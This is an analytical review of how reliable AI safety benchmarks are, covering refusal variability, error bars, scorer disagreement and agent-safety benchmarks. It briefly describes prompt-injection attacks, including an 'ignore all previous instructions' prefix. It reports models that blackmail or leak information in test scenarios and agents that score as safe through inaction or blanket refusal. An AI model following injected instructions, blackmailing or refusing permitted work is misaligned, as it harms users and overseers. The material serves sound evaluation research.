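Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely word. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how much this randomness affects refusals. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random choices) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judging model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

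Across the five seeds, an average of 7.8% of requests received more than one label at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1. Individual models ranged from 4.9% to 12.0% at temperature 0 and from 12.6% to 23.6% at temperature 1. A request counts if even one of its five labels differs, so these rates are higher than the chance that any single label is unusual, and they would rise with more seeds. For example, if a request has a 10% chance of an unusual label each time, its five labels will be mixed 41% of the time.

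Larsen also calculated how often the verdict on a single response matched the most common verdict, but only for Llama 3.1 8B and with a different judging model. The match rate was 92.5% when the most common verdict was taken across all 20 responses, which were generated at four temperatures. Most benchmarks use only one temperature. When the most common verdict was taken within a single temperature, the match rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures don't measure how often the verdict was correct, since a judging model can make the same mistake on all 20 responses.

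Many of the label changes were between refusal and partial compliance. On average, 24.9% of requests received more than one label across their 20 responses. This fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when Larsen counted it as full compliance. Consistency also varied by subject. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests had fewer than 16 matching labels out of 20, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did.

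All four models are small, and larger ones may be more consistent. Fewer verdicts changed when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested hosted models, but they used different prompts.

### Changes at temperature 0

In principle, a model at temperature 0 should give the same response every time. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen thinks the likely cause is tiny rounding differences that arise when the hardware processes requests in batches. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may then differ.

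The judging model, which ran at its default temperature of 1, also added some noise. Among requests with five identical responses, it still gave mixed labels to one of 643 for Llama 3.1 8B and nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 changed verdicts at temperature 0 therefore came from the judging model alone.

Serving problems can also be much larger than a rounding difference. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) had to discard 2,000 responses meant to come from Gemini 3 Pro because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. Adding more items would not have corrected that error.

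### One verdict and the average of 400

Suppose each response has a 10% chance of getting the less usual verdict for its item. If the evaluator samples three responses and takes the majority, the chance of an unusual result is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. The benchmark's average is much steadier than any one verdict, even without repeats. Over 400 such items, response sampling gives the average a standard deviation of

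√(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. A single response per item can therefore be good enough for comparing two models that are far apart, but not for deciding whether a model will refuse a particular request.

Majority voting helped less in Larsen's data than this calculation suggests. At temperature 1, using three responses instead of one raised agreement with the usual label from 90.3% to 94.8%. If every request had been equally noisy, three responses would have reached about 97%. The gain was smaller because the noise was concentrated in borderline requests, where a few more responses make little difference. If a model refuses a request 55% of the time, a majority vote of three responses will still give the less common verdict about 43% of the time, compared with 45% for a single response.

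A majority vote can also hide rare harmful behaviour. Under majority voting, a model that complies with a dangerous request one time in ten will pass that item 97.2% of the time. But someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Larsen found 454 pairs of model and request with at least one fully compliant response, and estimated that in 69% of them a persistent user would need no more than five attempts on average. For such risks, the rate of harmful responses is more useful than the majority result.

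The same problem affects tests of agents. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), one model did damage in 4 of 16 runs of the same task. At that rate, an auditor who ran the task once would have a 75% chance of seeing no damage.

### Standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged evaluators to report a standard error with every score. Miller treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from all the questions it could have asked. For pass-or-fail items, the standard error of the pass rate p over n items is

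SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The formula already includes both the choice of items and the sampling of responses. If the evaluator samples K responses to each item and averages them, the two can be separated:

SE² = (variance between items + average variance within items / K) / n

Suppose a model passes 300 of 400 items 90% of the time and the other 100 items 10% of the time. Its average pass rate is 70%. The variance between items is 0.12 and the variance within them is 0.09, so with one response per item the standard error is √(0.21/400), or 2.3 points. Sampling ten responses per item reduces it to 1.8 points and takes 4,000 responses. Doubling the number of items instead, with one response each, reduces it to 1.6 points and takes only 800. Repeats are worthwhile when new items are expensive, or when the evaluator wants to know about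 particular items.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, treats its test items as a fixed set rather than a sample, and reports exact rates on them without error bars for individual models. This is reasonable for describing results on those items, but a customer choosing a model needs to know how it will respond to other requests, so the uncertainty from the choice of items matters. Response sampling adds uncertainty both when describing results on the fixed items and when predicting responses to other requests.

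When two models answer the same items, the evaluator can compare them more precisely by working out the difference on each item first. Miller gives the standard error of the average difference as

√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' item scores. With standard errors of 2.3 points each and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 2.3 points. Ignoring the pairing would give 3.2. Even with pairing, small differences take many items to detect. In one of Miller's examples, an evaluator needs about 969 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. On the same assumptions, a 400-item benchmark could detect a difference of about 4.7 points.

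Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model's chance of passing is spread evenly from one third to 1 across the items of a true-or-false test. Its average score is 67%. At temperature 0 it always gives its likelier answer, so it passes every item where its chance was above one half, and its score rises to 75%. In a refusal test, the model would always refuse requests that it usually refuses, and the score would no longer include its occasional harmful answers. If customers use the model at temperature 1, the score at temperature 0 will overstate its safety.

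### Related items and small tests

The ordinary formula assumes that items are independent. Many benchmarks include groups of related items, such as several questions about the same passage, and a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

Here s_i and s_j are the scores on two different items from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. The clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on a reading test called DROP, but only 10% larger than the ordinary one on RACE-H, another reading test.

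Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly by drawing many tests of 100 mathematics problems. When each problem came from a different template, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across tests. The standard deviation rose to 9.2 points when the tests used ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval stayed the same width for these tests and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

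A standard rule from survey research predicts how much clustering matters. With m items per group and a correlation of ρ between items in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for mathematics templates but only 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software project. Qiu did not test harm benchmarks, but some have a similar structure, combining a short list of harmful requests with several ways of disguising each. If a benchmark has 40 requests in ten wordings each and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and its 400 items are about as informative as 108 unrelated ones.

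The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of groups. A related method resamples whole groups from the test. Qiu found that its 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates, and never when all the tasks came from one software project, because a single group gives no information about how groups differ. Qiu had more success estimating ρ from separate earlier data and widening the ordinary interval to match.

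Harm categories do not always count as clusters. In another experiment, Qiu grouped mathematics problems by subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals covered the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of problems changed from draw to draw, but 99% when the mix was fixed. A benchmark with fixed proportions of fraud and self-harm requests also has a fixed mix, though variants of a single fraud request would still be related.

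Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual interval can also be unreliable on small tests, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely at a perfect score. If a model refuses all of 50 requests, p(1 − p) is zero, and so is the standard error.

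Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. After 50 refusals out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%, so the model could still comply with one harmful request in 15. This is especially relevant to saturated refusal benchmarks, where perfect and near-perfect scores are common.

### How often reports include error bars

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that most give a single figure without a confidence interval. Of the 210, 198 included some acknowledgment of uncertainty, typically a disclaimer. Benchmark developers who tried to reduce the uncertainty mostly worked on the scorer, for example by having several raters vote. Few ran the same test more than once.

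Readers often lack the information to judge a published score for themselves. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 50,000 public results on ability and safety, each for one model on one metric of one benchmark. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of them, even though raising it from 0 to 1 in Larsen's tests more than doubled the share of requests with inconsistent verdicts. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, the scores came from just one organisation.

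An error bar based on the items alone would still leave out the scorer's mistakes. In an extreme case, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two software frameworks on a test of factual recall, mostly because the program that read the answers looked for a capital letter standing alone and sometimes took the word "I" as the model's choice. Fixing this cut the gap to 15 points. The error affected one framework far more than the other, so a larger test would only have made the false result look more certain.

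### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell designed an experiment to separate the effect of the scorer from that of the prompts. They took five harm benchmarks whose categories all come from the usage policies of major AI companies, and scored the responses to each benchmark's prompts with all five scorers, which gave 25 combinations. They tested 13 models with downloadable weights: four standard assistants, three versions altered to remove their refusals, and six that developers had trained further, some for finance or medicine.

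Each model answered each prompt once, at temperature 0.6, and all five scorers judged that response, so differences between scorers on the same prompts can't come from response sampling. In the table, spread is the average standard deviation of the unsafe rate. The researchers left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of analyses that depended on telling models apart because it marked almost everything unsafe.

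| Benchmark | What its scorer counts as unsafe | Judging model | Spread of its scorer across prompt sets | Spread of its prompts across scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | A response that raises an ethical concern | GPT-4o-mini | 0.139 | 0.197 |
| HEx-PHI | 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy violation | GPT-4o-mini | 0.090 | 0.142 |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | Llama 3 70B | 0.056 | 0.108 |
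| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | GPT-4o-mini | 0.142 | 0.107 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | ChatGLM2-6B | – | – |

The unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when only the scorer changed and 0.099 when only the prompts changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, and a count of 8 or more would occur 29% of the time if either effect were equally likely to be larger. Their test, which also accounts for the size of each difference, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.05. The gap was widest for models with their refusals removed and for those with specialist training, so a panel of ordinary assistants might have shown a smaller one.

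Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that strict thresholds and explicit instructions make a scorer more stable across prompt sets. JailbreakBench's scorer fits this explanation, but it also marked relatively few responses unsafe, and rates near zero can't vary much. The pattern across prompt sets is clearer. Scorers agreed more on JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, whose designers chose requests with specific, achievable answers, than on HarmEval, whose designers filtered prompts for toxic language.

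The experiment compares whole scorers, each a combination of judging model, instructions, scale and threshold, so it can't show which of these causes the differences. Replacing the judging model alone might produce little of the difference or most of it.

### Which models change places

A harsh scorer can raise every model's unsafe rate without changing their order, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ranked the 13 models under each combination. The top and bottom of the rankings hardly changed, with Gemma 2 always among the three safest models and two of the models without refusals always among the four least safe.

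Ranks in the middle were much less stable. Seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 had standard deviations of 1.30 to 2.57 places, compared with at most 0.78 for the six most stable models. Depending on the combination, the finance model WiroAI-Finance moved across nine places, while another finance model and the medical model Meditron3 each moved across six.

Some of this movement is expected, because a model in the middle can move in both directions and may have models with similar scores on either side. The ranks vary with the prompts as well as the scorer, so not all the movement comes from rescoring. Still, a hospital is more likely to choose between models like these than between an ordinary assistant and one with its refusals removed. If two models swap places when the scorer changes, a single benchmark is weak evidence for preferring either.

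### Where benchmarks agree about harm

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then looked at individual categories of harm, using an approach that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske introduced in 1959. If two benchmarks both measure fraud, their fraud rankings should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with its own benchmark's rankings for other harms. Otherwise the scores may depend more on the benchmark than on the harm.

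| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
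| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

The first four categories meet the criterion, but three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 unrelated models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.94, so the order of the top six categories means little. The large gaps at the bottom are better evidence of real differences between categories. A claim that one model protects privacy better than another may depend on which benchmark the evaluator used.

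Three of the 13 models don't refuse requests, which probably pushes up the correlations in the last column, because a model without refusals will do badly on fraud, malware and most other categories. The high correlations may therefore be weak evidence of whether the categories can be told apart among ordinary assistants.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most. Some were questions about how surveillance cameras or data breaches could expose private information. Some scorers marked any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others did so only if it included practical steps. Other prompts were about how a person might react to someone collecting their travel history without consent, and the scorers differed on whether discussing the scenario was harmful. The benchmarks' shared labels hide disagreements about what counts as harm, and averaging more responses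 won't resolve them.

### Generalizability theory

Gringras used generalizability theory to estimate how much an overall safety score depends on the choice of tests. Truong and Koyejo's formula for splitting noise between items and scorers is based on the same theory. Gringras used benchmarks in place of items and scaffolds in place of scorers. A scaffold is the software around a model, which might give it tools or split a task into parts. The result, G, would be 1 if every selection of benchmarks and scaffolds gave the models the same relative scores.

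The study collected 60,112 scored responses from six models on TruthfulQA and three other benchmarks, which covered social bias, sycophancy, and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The main calculation used only five models because of the discarded Gemini responses. It gave a G of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

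Taken at face value, a G of 0.251 means that the models' true overall safety has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the choice of tests adds noise of about 4.5 points. Most of that noise comes from models ranking differently on different benchmarks. Gringras estimates that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to only 0.51. If nearly all the noise comes from the benchmarks, the Spearman–Brown formula suggests that reaching 0.80 would take about 48 benchmarks.

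The interval is too wide to support such precise planning. With five models, the data are consistent with an overall score that is anywhere from worthless to quite reliable. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks and models are included. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises G to 0.58, and a method that can include all six models gives 0.37. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as finding near-zero generalizability, which matches the estimate of 0.00 before the exclusions but is too strong for the corrected result. Gringras concludes that a single combined score should not decide whether a company releases a model, and the wide interval alone justifies that conclusion.

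A low G wouldn't necessarily mean that the individual benchmarks are poor. A model can resist flattery but still show social bias, or the reverse. A basketball rating that combined free throws with rebounds would have the same problem, even if it measured both perfectly. These differences count as noise only when the goal is a single score for overall safety.

Question format can change the result even within one benchmark. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of safe responses on sycophancy was 19.6 points higher in the open-ended form, and the top model changed from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6. A judging model scored the open-ended answers and a fixed rule scored the multiple-choice ones, so the gap combines the effects of format and scorer.

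## Agent-safety benchmarks against simple baselines

An agent that can send emails, move money or delete files can do harm through its actions as well as its writing. Four agent benchmarks appear often in safety research, and they put the model in quite different positions.

| Benchmark | Situation | To do well, the model must | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | A written record of what some agent did | Say whether the actions were safe | Comparison with human labels |
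| InjecAgent | A harmless request, with an attacker's instruction hidden in a tool's output | Ignore the attacker | Fixed rules that check which tool the model uses next |
| AgentHarm | A user openly asks for a harmful task with several steps | Refuse, or fail | A checklist for each task, with partial credit |
| AgentDojo | Simulated email, chat, travel and bank accounts that contain hidden instructions | Finish the user's task and ignore the attacker | Software that checks what changed in the accounts |

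*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) contains 569 records. Trained annotators labelled each one safe or unsafe. The model being tested writes an analysis of each record and then gives a verdict, so the benchmark tests judgement, not conduct. InjecAgent is the source of 414 records, so two of the four benchmarks share material.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The model is given the request and the output containing the attacker's instruction, and is scored on what it does next rather than on a whole task. An enhanced version begins the attacker's text with a command to ignore all previous instructions, which raised GPT-4's rate of following the attacker from 24% to 47%.

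*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks for agents with simulated tools. One task is to find a passport forger and email an order. The checklist for this task covers whether the agent used the right tools in the right order and wrote to the right address. A language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 cases. A later version has 949, according to *SecOPD* (2026). AgentDojo reports the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes under attack, and the share of attacks that succeed.

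Youting Wang and colleagues ran all four benchmarks for *Safety, or Just Capability?* to find out whether a developer choosing a model could use one score in place of another. They tested up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine organisations. They got usable results for 21 models on R-Judge, 22 on InjecAgent and 19 on AgentHarm, but only five on AgentDojo, too few for a correlation.

### Always answering "unsafe"

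Yuan and colleagues rank models on R-Judge by F1. It combines precision, the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is π, the share of records that really are unsafe. Therefore

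F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

The current release of R-Judge has 571 records, 301 of them unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program's F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 real models in the audit scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The original paper used an easier baseline, a coin flip, which has an F1 of 0.513. Four of its 11 models beat the coin flip, but only GPT-4o, with an F1 of 0.745, beat the constant answer.

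F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record as safe. The share of safe records that a model labels correctly is its specificity, and balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of record equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

Always answering "unsafe" gives a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, which average 0.5. Always answering "safe" reverses the two values and gives the same average. A program that answers "unsafe" at random with probability q has a recall of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which also average 0.5. A program can reliably score higher only if it can distinguish unsafe records from safe ones.

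Two models from the audit show how much this matters. The recall figures and the F1 for Llama-3.1-8B were calculated from the published scores.

| | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1.00 | 0.04 | about 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | about 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.702 | 0.76 |

Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini have about the same F1 score, but they make different errors. Llama-3.1-8B labels nearly everything unsafe, while o3-mini misses almost half of the unsafe records but rarely flags a safe one.

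F1 can also fall when balanced accuracy improves. When Yuan and colleagues added two worked examples to ChatGPT's prompt, its F1 fell from 0.450 to 0.201, while its balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 0.508 to 0.547, because it answered "unsafe" much less often.

Balanced accuracy isn't right for every purpose. A bank might reasonably give recall more weight because it considers a missed theft worse than a false alarm. But it still wouldn't want a monitor that flags every transaction, so beating that constant answer is a sensible minimum standard, as beating Marcel is for baseball forecasts. This matters because researchers still use R-Judge. For example, *StepGuard* (2026) includes it in tests of guard models, which check an agent's actions for danger.

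The choice of metric affects whether R-Judge looks like a test of general ability, which is the concern behind the Safetywashing study. Across 20 models, the rank correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but 0.16 for specificity.

### Scoring well by doing nothing

A simple baseline for benchmarks that test conduct is an agent that never uses a tool. It can't commit fraud or obey a hidden instruction, so it would look perfectly safe. AgentDojo exposes such an agent by also reporting how many ordinary tasks it completes. AgentHarm includes a harmless version of every task for the same purpose, but performance on those versions doesn't affect the harm score.

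Wang and colleagues define AgentHarm safety as 1 minus the average share of the checklist that the agent completed. A model that tries to commit the crime and fails therefore gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score, 0.89, of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, but it was also among the weakest on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. We can't tell from the safety score alone how much of it came from refusal and how much from incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed a similar effect on AgentDojo, where more capable models were easier to attack, and suggest that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works.

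InjecAgent (Zhan et al.) instead excludes invalid outputs, such as badly formatted ones, and calculates the attack success rate from the rest. In the audit, Llama-3.1-8B produced valid outputs in 116 of 300 cases and resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. Its resistance rate would be 73.7% if every invalid output counted as safe and 12.3% if every one counted as a successful attack. All 300 of o3-mini's outputs were valid, so its 87.3% resistance rate doesn't depend on how invalid outputs are counted.

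Capable models can also score well through inaction. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on AgentDojo under the default prompt. But the researchers saw in the transcripts that the model often put off financial tasks when details were missing, so they changed the prompt to tell it that it had enough information to act. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks that test agents' behaviour and found that 24 report safety without any measure of usefulness, so they would not detect this problem.

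### Three rankings of 18 models

The table shows five of the 18 models with scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Higher is safer in every column.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

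Across all models available for each pair of benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The choice of items explains little of this disagreement. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into halves, the two halves gave similar results, with a reliability of at least 0.96 for the full test.

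The three benchmarks test different behaviours, so they can rank models differently even if none of them is bad. But a developer who replaces one score with another may well choose a different model.

Across 18 models, the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was +0.02. An early version of the audit, which covered only the first seven models, found a correlation of −0.64. That suggested a trade-off, in which models that did less harm also raised more false alarms about harmless behaviour.

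When two scores are unrelated, their rank correlation across m models has a standard deviation of

1 / √(m − 1)

which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. The early result was therefore only about 1.6 standard deviations from zero. Wang and colleagues also drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, and a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. That is about what chance would produce if the scores had nothing to do with each other.

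The figure of 0.02 is imprecise. With 18 unrelated models, the data are compatible with a true value between about −0.45 and 0.48, and leaving out a single developer changed the estimate to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on which one was left out. The larger panel removed the evidence for a trade-off but did not rule out a moderate one.

The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU also shrank, from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20. The first correlation would pass the usual significance tests, but those tests assume that the models are a random sample, and the first few a researcher runs may not be.

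### A second comparison, with a doubtful column

Li and colleagues ran 12 newer models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. The last has 40 scenarios in which an agent under pressure to meet a target may break ethical or legal rules. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. For k rankings of m models without ties,

W = 12S / (k²(m³ − m))

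where S is the sum of squared distances between each model's total rank and the average total. The average correlation between pairs of rankings is then (kW − 1)/(k − 1). They found a W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results and concluded that the rankings agreed no better than random ones. With four rankings, chance alone gives a W of about 0.25, so 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.20.

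The data are too weak to support much of a conclusion, though. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models had no successful attacks and the other had one in 50, so the ranking is almost a complete tie. AgentHarm separated Grok 4.20, with a harm score of 0.74, from ten models between 0.04 and 0.20. Discrimination among those ten was only about 0.36 by the formula from the worked example.

The AgentDojo results are also hard to reconcile with other tests. Li and colleagues report that attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 40% of the time against Grok 4.20. They attribute this to highly capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones. Yet in 2025, attacks in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the benchmark for a widely used evaluation framework, succeeded 8.5% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% of the time against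 GPT-4o. VentureBeat, citing the developer's documentation, also reports that a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a system with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards.

A reversed scale is one possible explanation. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as 1 minus AgentDojo's "security" value. In the original design, the security function checks whether the attacker's goal was met, so subtracting its result from 1 would give the share of attacks that failed. The Inspect Evals documentation describes the value both as avoiding the attacker's goal and as the attack success rate. The published scores don't show whether the scale was reversed.

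Reversing the AgentDojo column would change the conclusion. W, recalculated from the rounded scores with an allowance for ties, is 0.19 with the column as published and 0.56 with it reversed. The second figure corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.41 and would be unlikely to arise by chance, although much of the agreement comes from Grok 4.20, which would then rank last on all four benchmarks. Until someone checks the column's direction, the audit by Wang and colleagues is the better evidence that agent benchmarks disagree.

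Rankings can also depend on the attacker's goal. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash was the hardest model to push towards an incorrect result on language tasks, with an attack success rate of 9.6%. Claude Opus 5 was the hardest to push towards a harmful result, at 4.1%.

### Allowing for general knowledge

A safety score may predict an outcome only because more capable models do better on both. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues combined each model's results on MMLU and GPQA into a knowledge score and calculated partial rank correlations. The procedure has three steps:

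1. Rank the models by safety score, by outcome and by knowledge.
2. Use each model's knowledge rank to predict its safety rank and its outcome rank, and keep the errors of both predictions.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of errors.

A positive result means that models which are safer than their knowledge would suggest also tend to do better on the outcome than their knowledge would suggest. A common formula gives nearly the same answer from the three ordinary correlations:

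partial r = (r_so − r_sk × r_ok) / √( (1 − r_sk²)(1 − r_ok²) )

where s is the safety score, o the outcome and k knowledge. Suppose knowledge has a correlation of 0.5 with the safety score and 0.6 with the outcome. A correlation of 0.30 between safety score and outcome is then exactly what knowledge alone would produce, and the partial correlation is 0. If the observed correlation is 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.29. Squaring this and multiplying by the variation that knowledge leaves unexplained, 1 − 0.6², gives a ΔR² of 0.05, so the safety score would explain another 5% of the variation in the outcome.

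Wang and colleagues used three outcomes from outside the four benchmarks. The first row of results shows ordinary correlations, and the other rows show partial correlations. Each correlation is based on 19 to 21 models.

| | Success at retail tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
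| R-Judge balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

### Task success

τ²-bench measures an agent's success at retail tasks in which it deals with a simulated customer over several turns. Knowledge predicted this success fairly well, and none of the safety scores detectably improved the prediction.

The panel of 18 models was too small to detect anything but a large effect. A partial correlation would have to be about 0.62 for the study to have an 80% chance of finding it. A safety score could therefore explain more than a third of the variation that knowledge doesn't explain, and the study would still miss it fairly often. The 95% interval for InjecAgent runs from −0.28 to 0.62, and the one for AgentHarm from −0.79 to 0.23. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 unrelated models. The knowledge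 score is also an incomplete baseline, because MMLU and GPQA don't test planning or tool use.

Even a precisely estimated correlation of zero with task success would not count against the benchmarks. Clubs want wins, so a basketball statistic that doesn't improve predictions of wins has a shortcoming, but nobody runs AgentHarm to find out which model will handle a shop's returns most efficiently. An agent could be excellent at retail work and also willing to help with fraud, and a very cautious one might lose sales. Wang and colleagues included task success to check that the safety scores measured something other than competence. For that purpose, a lack of correlation would be good news, but the intervals are too wide to establish that either.

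### Blackmail and leaks

The second outcome is closer to safety. Each model made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44, though the 95% interval of −0.85 to 0.09 includes zero.

None of the safety scores added a detectable amount here, but the study had only about a 35% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.4. The R-Judge result depended on the metric. On a common panel of 18 models, it was +0.41 using specificity and −0.46 using recall. After five more models were added to the 20 with R-Judge results, the specificity figure fell to +0.23.

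Wang and colleagues then tested the link with knowledge on two more batches of models. The correlation was +0.54 among the six usable models in the first batch and +0.01 among the 13 in the second. Across all 40 models, it was −0.16. Before running the second batch, they had predicted that the pooled correlation would fall between −0.20 and 0.25 and that its interval would exclude the original −0.44. The correlation fell in the predicted range, but its interval, from −0.54 to 0.22, included −0.44.

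The results therefore don't show that knowledge makes models more likely to blackmail, or that the link has disappeared in newer models. The 40 models include the 21 that first suggested the pattern, so the pooled figure isn't an independent test. The outcome measure is also rough, because its blackmail and leaking halves agreed only moderately (reliability 0.70). Some of the remaining variation is associated with the developer, since models from different companies often behaved very differently despite similar knowledge scores.

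### Jailbreaks

The only clear increment was between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. The jailbreak test put 50 harmful requests from StrongREJECT into three published templates. With only one template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, which created a ceiling, and the partial correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50. Averaging over three templates removed the ceiling and raised the partial correlation to 0.72.

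The correlation of 0.72 squares to 0.52, so AgentHarm accounts for about half of the variation in jailbreak rankings that knowledge does not explain. Resampling whole developers gives a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 for the correlation, so the share could be as low as 3% or as high as 94%.

Two models had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90, which would mean they were very safe on it, the correlation would fall to 0.46 and its interval would include zero. The choice of judging model matters less. The correlation was still 0.67 when Wang and colleagues replaced the official score with the rate at which agents refused the AgentHarm tasks, as judged by a Gemini model.

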